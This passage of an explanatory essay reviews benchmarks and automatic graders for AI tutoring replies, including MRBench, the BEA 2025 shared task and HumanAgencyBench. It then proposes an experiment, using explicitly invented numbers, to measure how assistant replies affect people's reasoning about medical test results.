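| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 84% | 81% | 77% |
| Mistral | 93% | 73% | 86% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 95% | 59% |
| Human expert | 76% | 63% | 91% | 67% |
| Gemini | 63% | 40% | 68% | 38% |
| Phi-3 | 29% | 26% | 74% | 18% |

All of these models are old. The first two have identical scores, to two decimal places, for recognizing and locating mistakes in both halves of the benchmark. That looks like a copying error, so it is safer not to compare them on those scores.

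Maurya and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is good at answering questions but a relatively poor tutor, because it gave away the answer 47% of the time. The human experts located fewer mistakes than GPT-4, perhaps because their replies averaged only 85 characters, compared with 198 for GPT-4.

### Can a model do the grading?

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers would like a model to grade replies instead. Maurya and colleagues tried two, Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text. Both models' grades correlated poorly, and often negatively, with the human grades. For example, when Prometheus 2 judged whether Phi-3 had recognized the mistake, the correlation was −0.67. Only the grades for sounding natural correlated positively for nearly every tutor, and those correlations never exceeded 0.18.

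The researchers suspect that the two models don't understand teaching well enough. But a judge that understood nothing would produce correlations near zero, so the strongly negative ones suggest that the scores were reversed. The instructions told the judge to write 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no". A model that usually gives better work a higher score may have given good replies a 3. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the researchers say that they tried only one set of instructions.

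A competition the next year produced better graders. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, report that more than 50 teams took part, most of them building automatic graders for one or more of four questions:

| Question | Accuracy of always giving the commonest grade | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the mistake | 74% | 88% | 0.72 |
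| Locates it | 58% | 77% | 0.60 |
| Gives guidance | 53% | 71% | 0.58 |
| Makes the next step clear | 49% | 76% | 0.71 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three grades. A grader that always answered "yes" to the first question would be right 74% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.85 on "yes" and zero on the other two grades, so its macro F1 would be only 0.28.

The best scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92 when the organizers counted "yes" and "to some extent" as the same grade. But under the definitions from Maurya and colleagues, a reply whose guidance is completely wrong gets "to some extent" because it still offers guidance, so the merged grade puts wrong guidance together with good guidance. In *MSA at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Hikal, Basem and colleagues (2025) describe the system that won the guidance category. They instructed the model to grade incorrect guidance "no". A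 developer testing an assistant on medical arguments should grade the truth of its replies separately.

About 97% of the time, another entry correctly identified which of nine tutors had written a reply. So an automatic grader might do well partly by recognizing a tutor's style and predicting the grade that tutor usually gets, which wouldn't help it grade a new assistant.

Whether a reply locates the mistake remains hard to grade. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried 120 combinations of open models and training methods on the same kind of data. Their best macro F1 was 0.77 for judging whether a tutor recognized a mistake and 0.53 for judging whether the tutor located it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 0.68 on location in another team's tests. Reasoning before answering didn't help. One model's score on recognition fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when it reasoned first, because it began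 solving the student's problem instead of grading the tutor. Training it on additional, artificial examples brought the score back to 0.72.

Two automatic graders can also disagree widely. When Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 grade its own factually correct replies, it rated 76% of them as making the next step clear. A small model trained for grading rated 20% of them that way. The small model was probably more accurate here, since GPT-5's replies often gave the full solution and left the student nothing to do.

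But the small model overrated a tutor that asked general questions. It found a clear next step in 92% of that tutor's replies, while GPT-5 classified fewer than 5% as clearly recognizing the student's mistake. A question like "Can you explain how you got that?" gives the student something to do even if the tutor hasn't noticed a mistake. If developers reward an assistant for such grades, it could end up asking the same question about every argument.

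### The three sample replies

Here are reasonable grades for the three original replies to our user:

| Reply | Recognizes the mistake | Locates it | Withholds the answer | Gives guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disputing | To some extent | No | No | To some extent |
| Questioning | To some extent | To some extent | Yes | Yes |

The disputing reply says that about ten in eleven people who test positive are healthy. This contradicts step 4 without mentioning it, and reveals the answer without explaining the mistake that led to 90%. The questioning reply never says that there is a mistake, but its questions direct attention to the healthy people whom the user left out.

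If "yes" is worth one point and "to some extent" half a point, the locating and questioning replies both score 3 and the disputing reply scores 1. Without the third column, the locating reply still scores 3 but the questioning reply scores 2. The locating reply therefore scores higher only if giving the answer isn't counted as a fault. It may be a fault when the user is a student who is practicing, but it isn't for our user.

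### What a classroom rubric misses

Every conversation in MRBench contains a mistake or confusion, so a tutor that objected to everything would not be penalized for false alarms. Outside mathematics, it can also be unclear whether an argument contains a mistake.

Even the competition had a case like this, and it was the hardest conversation for the automatic graders. In the problem, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student calculated 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, then objected, on a fair reading of the wording, that these numbers are not the same.

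GPT-4 told the student that 6, 9 and 3 were correct and explained what the problem meant. The annotators answered "no" to all four evaluation questions about this reply. A human expert said that the problem was confusing and that the answer should be 18, the total for each person. The expert's reply got "yes" for locating the mistake. Everyone agreed on the division and differed only in how they interpreted the problem.

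The phrase "people like me" in step 1 of our user's argument is ambiguous in the same way. The best reply might be to ask what the user means by it, but a grader who expects replies to point out a mistake would mark that one down.

Another problem is that value judgements can lead graders to disagree about a reply even when neither has made an error. A grader who thinks 50% is a foolish threshold for treatment might give full marks to a reply that calls step 5 a mistake, while a grader with a different attitude to risk might not.

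The rubric also doesn't account for bad arguments with true conclusions. In a mathematics exercise, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a tutor can reject both. But suppose a second positive test had given our user enough reason for treatment. An assistant that replied "Step 4 is wrong, so you don't need treatment" would still get full marks for recognizing and locating the mistake, even though it committed the argument from fallacy. Graders could catch this by also asking whether the assistant claims more about the conclusion than the mistake justifies.

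Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) fill some of these gaps with *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests six behaviors that they think support people's ability to direct their own lives. Each behavior has 500 simulated user messages. OpenAI's o3 model grades each reply by starting at ten points and deducting for faults.

In the misinformation test, the user sends a paragraph containing one false statement and makes no request. An assistant loses all ten points for repeating the false statement as fact, seven for ignoring it, and three for correcting it without giving evidence or reasons. It also loses five for calling a true statement false. The average score for 25 models was about 40%, and the best, GPT-5 with reasoning, scored 85%.

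In another test, the user strongly values something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant loses five points for pressing the user to give up the value and three for subtler steering, which includes unsolicited counterarguments. Anthropic's models scored highest over the six behaviors but lowest on this one, at 25%.

This test fits step 5 fairly well but could be too strict. An assistant might lose three points just for asking whether the user really thinks unnecessary side effects are as bad as going untreated, even though that question leaves the decision to the user.

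The learning test scores revealed answers more fairly than MRBench does, because it deducts seven points for a full solution only when the user has asked for guidance without the answer.

To check o3's grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. Agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.32 between an individual and the average of the others. So a strong model can match the average human judgment better than a typical person does, though on questions like these that judgment may be wrong.

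### Measuring the effect on people

None of these grades shows how a reply affects people's beliefs. The most direct measure is the change in how people rate the conclusion, which Costello and colleagues used for conspiracy theories. A model wrote the statement that each person rated, so the researchers also asked whether it accurately described the person's view. In their second experiment, they excluded 88 people who said it didn't.

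Our user should rate their confidence in two statements, "I am ill" and "Steps 1 to 3 make it likely that I am ill". A reply that only shows a flaw in the argument should lower the second rating, but how much the first should fall is a separate question.

Researchers can measure discernment with the same gap used in the belief-bias experiments, which is the share of good arguments that people accept minus the share of flawed arguments they accept.

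Researchers can use the Brier score to compare confidence with accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that a patient is ill scores 0.9² = 0.81 if the patient is healthy and 0.1² = 0.01 if the patient is ill. Lower scores are better, so people do badly if they are very sure and wrong.

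Measuring users' unassisted accuracy requires new cases. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged whether news items were real. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% when they discussed the items with an AI, but returned to about 60% when they judged new items without it. Testing only the discussed items would have made the AI seem very effective. The later month-long study by Rani and colleagues also found no lasting improvement.

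Finally, researchers can ask whether people felt pressured or free to disagree. The answers matter in their own right, but Buçinca and colleagues found that they don't predict how much people learn.

### An experiment to compare the replies

A good experiment would have people write the arguments themselves, as our user did. Each participant could read files on several patients who tested positive for a disease. Each file would give the test's error rates and the share of similar people who have the disease. Participants would then write a step-by-step argument about whether they think each patient is ill.

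The same test, with the error rates from our user's argument, can produce all four combinations of argument and conclusion:

| | Patient turns out to be ill | Patient turns out to be healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of similar people are ill | Good argument, true conclusion | Good argument, false conclusion |
| One in 100 similar people is ill | Flawed argument, true conclusion | Flawed argument, false conclusion |

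In each case the conclusion is that the patient is ill. A "good" argument here makes its conclusion likely, not certain. The chance of illness is about 91% in the top row and about 9% in the bottom row. The researchers would have to read the written steps, because the bad rule behind step 4 gives nearly the right figure in the top row.

After people had written their arguments, the researchers would randomly assign them to five groups. Every assistant except the last would have the patient's file and the result of a later, more accurate examination:

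- The locating assistant names the step that fails, or says that every step holds.
- The disputing assistant uses the later examination to argue against the conclusion, or agrees if the examination supports it.
- The questioning assistant only asks about the person's reasoning.
- The combined assistant does all three.
- The last assistant chats about something unrelated.

People write their arguments before they are randomly assigned a reply, so the researchers could compare the replies only among those who made the mistake, and the comparison would still be randomized.

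The most informative cases are patients who test positive for the rare disease and do have it. A reply that locates the mistake should lower a participant's estimate from 90% to 9%, which is the right figure given the file, even though it is further from the truth about this patient. An assistant that disputes conclusions would see that the examination had found the disease, agree with the participant's conclusion and leave the mistake uncorrected.

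These patients could also distort the results. Only 9 of the 98 people flagged for the rare disease are ill, so the correct estimate is about 9%. But if the researchers used equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in the bottom row, someone who always said 9% would have an average Brier score of 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.41 for someone who always said 90%. If the researchers weighted the patients to match the true proportion, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.74.

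Four weeks later, everyone would judge 16 new arguments without an assistant, eight good and eight flawed. Half could be about other subjects, such as spam filters and smoke alarms, to see whether people recognize the mistake outside medicine. The numbers below are invented, to show how the measures could conflict:

| Reply | Fall in belief in false conclusions (points) | Good arguments accepted later | Flawed arguments accepted later | Discernment (points) |
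|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 30 | 77% | 37% | 40 |
| Disputing | 45 | 64% | 52% | 12 |
| Questioning | 12 | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| Combined | 43 | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 75% | 62% | 13 |

In this invented result, the disputing reply changes beliefs the most but scores lowest on discernment. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, people who received this reply accept flawed arguments 10 points less often, but they also accept good arguments 11 points less often, so they have only become more suspicious of arguments in general. Researchers would still favor this reply if they measured beliefs only at the end of the conversation, or if they came back later but tested only flawed arguments.

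The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If people's discernment scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the researchers need about 140 people per group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. They need about 880 per group to detect a 4-point difference, like the invented one between the locating and combined replies. If a quarter of the participants drop out over the four weeks, the researchers would have to start with about 190 per group for the 10-point difference or 1,180 for the 4-point difference.

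One more task could show whether people had learned to check an argument or only to trust the assistant. After the final test, the assistant could wrongly object to a good argument, claiming that a patient's chance of illness is 9% when half of similar people are ill. Participants who understand the count can work out that the assistant is wrong, while those who only remember that it was right last time will probably accept the objection. The researchers would then have to tell all participants that the objection was false.
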